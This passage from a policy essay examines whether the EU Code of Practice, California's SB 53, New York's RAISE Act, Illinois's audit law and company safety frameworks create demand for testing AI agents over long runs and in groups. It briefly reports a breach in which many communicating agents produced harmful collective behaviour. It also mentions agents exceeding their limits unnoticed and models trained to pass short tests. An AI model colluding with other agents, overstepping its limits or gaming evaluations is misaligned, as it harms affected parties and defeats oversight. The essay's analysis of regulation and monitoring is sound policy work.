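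The duty to monitor models after release could produce the most realistic evidence on long runs. A developer that sells its own agent product has to monitor the model within that product. But the Code only gives examples of monitoring methods to consider, from user feedback to analysis of usage logs. A developer could choose feedback forms and learn little about an agent that exceeded its limits unnoticed in the third week of a run.

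### Whether the Code has changed anything yet

In August 2026, about a year after the Code named collusion, the Cooperative AI Foundation found that few system cards included multi-agent tests.

This weakens the weak-demand explanation less than it seems to. The duty was never clear, as the filling station example shows, and the Commission had only just gained its enforcement powers. Some of the evidence may also be unpublished, because developers give the AI Office their full reports but have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Still, the Hugging Face breach changed OpenAI's published research plans within about six weeks, while there is no sign that the Code's reference to collusion had changed them in the previous year.

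A second breach of that kind would at least test the Code's rules on incidents. A developer must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The final report must include a root-cause analysis that covers what contributed to the model's outputs. The outside investigation at OpenAI left out how the agents' behaviour arose in training, and this rule gives the AI Office a basis for asking about it. The breach could also lead other companies to revisit their own safety justifications, since the Code gives an incident or near miss involving a similar model as an example of a reason to do so.

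### What the companies' own policies look for

Companies' own rules can also create demand for evidence. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers as of December 2025. Nine of them set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards or stop. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

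In METR's list of the threats each policy covers, none of the twelve policies has a separate item for failures between AI systems or for worsening behaviour over long runs. The closest categories are misalignment at Google DeepMind, loss of control at Naver and xAI, and advanced autonomy at Microsoft. Several companies have changed their policies since, including Anthropic in February 2026.

Capability thresholds are badly suited to testing the two premises. Testers can learn whether a model can help design a weapon by seeing it succeed a few times, and one instance of the model in a short run is often enough. But to learn whether it keeps to its limits for a month, they have to watch for a failure that may be rare and come late. The laws also focus mostly on capabilities. SB 53 calls for companies to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The Code requires risk tiers to be based on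 capabilities, with a model's tendencies as an optional addition.

The order of events suggests that lawmakers took this focus from the companies. Developers first published such policies in 2023, and sixteen companies promised to publish their own at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. California's legislature then described these frameworks as an industry best practice and required them from the largest developers. This fits Critch's view that missing research can keep regulation weak. If companies had been testing groups of agents in 2024, the statutes might well have included a threshold for collusion.

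Even a strict law like Illinois's can leave this gap in place. From 2028 at the earliest, the state will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York only require developers to describe how they use third parties, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a "self-described policy commitment". But according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois auditor examines whether the developer complies with the Act and has adequate internal controls for compliance. A company can therefore pass its audit without testing how agents behave in groups, if neither its own framework nor the Act requires such a test.

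### Calls to test agents in groups

The framework by Reid and colleagues covers multi-agent systems in more detail than any of the four laws. Australia's industry department funded it and published it in August 2026. For each risk, the framework identifies who could act and where nobody is in a position to. It makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the government to anything, so it informs regulators but does not require developers to provide evidence.

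The framework helps show why a regulator could sensibly apply its first mandate to fleets with a single owner. When one organisation governs all the agents, it can test the whole system. When several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, each controls only its own part, and on the open internet there may be no central authority. A law that made one developer prove the safety of other companies' agents would require evidence that the developer couldn't gather alone, and it would also be unclear who was to blame when something went wrong.

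In September 2026, experts told Politico that developers should test agents in large groups instead of one by one, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, said his main worry about the Hugging Face breach was that a thousand communicating agents had produced behaviour no single agent could have. Imogen Stead of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wanted faster incident reports and real-time monitoring data for governments as well as companies. Andrew Strait, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, complained that alignment had become a stand-in for AI safety as a whole.

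These are the opinions of a few people, gathered soon after a dramatic failure, but Russell's point agrees with what the investigators found in OpenAI's records. The experts also thought that companies, governments and international bodies must first agree on how to test. Without that agreement, legal duties don't lead to funding.

### The case against early mandates

The strongest objection to legally requiring tests of long runs and of groups of AI systems is that the available tests are poor and a law could keep them in use. Suppose a state had adopted the ten-turn version of SAGE in 2026 and set a maximum failure rate. Developers would have trained their models to resist a pushy simulated user for ten turns, and a model that passed would have met the legal standard for long runs without completing one. A company whose model had passed would then have little reason to develop anything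 better, which is what Buhl and colleagues warn can happen with specific rules.

A pass mark could also be nearly arbitrary. LPS-Bench gave very different results for the same model when researchers reran some of the cases, so a law based on such a test could reward or punish a developer largely because of which cases the testers happened to run.

Correcting a law also takes a long time. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the amended act takes effect in January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). If the leading model changes about every seven weeks, as Epoch AI's median suggests, around eleven models could have held the lead in that time.

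Demanding tests, by contrast, are expensive. The $114 million estimated earlier for 3,000 month-long runs is over a fifth of a year's revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold, and the company would have to repeat the work for each new model. Lawmakers can impose a general duty instead of naming a test, but a general duty is open to the objection Governor Hochul raised to the first version of the RAISE Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

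This supports the rival explanation, applied to lawmakers instead of researchers. The Code's preamble calls the search for effective methods "an evolving challenge", and its drafters had good reason not to require a test that didn't exist.

Waiting also has a drawback, because few people build tests that nobody asks for. A mandate could also solve a funding problem that companies can't easily solve alone. If a law required all five developers in the earlier example to share the cost of the research project, each would pay $600,000 and avoid a $2 million share of the damage. The Code encourages developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure but does not require them to share the cost.

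The objection that tests are poor applies mainly to setting pass marks. A regulator could require developers to test a group of AI systems and report the result, without deciding what result is good enough. This would be cheap for short multi-agent tests, and if companies chose different tests, regulators could see which ones found real problems. The case for waiting is stronger for month-long runs, which cost more and have no established test. But requiring companies to report breaches during the longest runs they already carry out would add relatively little expense.

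Regulators could also require developers to state which conditions their safety arguments cover. The European Code almost does this already, since a developer must justify in detail why a model's risks are acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The AI Office could expect the list to include the length of a run and the number of interacting instances. A developer with evidence only for runs of up to a day and groups of up to ten would then have to say so. If the developer published these limits, the software company could see that running fifty instances for a month was well outside them.

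This would require no new test, and it would give product teams a reason to want the research, because a narrow limit makes an agent harder to sell. A developer might claim a wide limit on weak evidence, so someone competent would have to check the claim. New York's financial regulator has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act. If that power covers the content of safety frameworks, the regulator could add such a requirement and revise it as tests improve, without waiting for the legislature.
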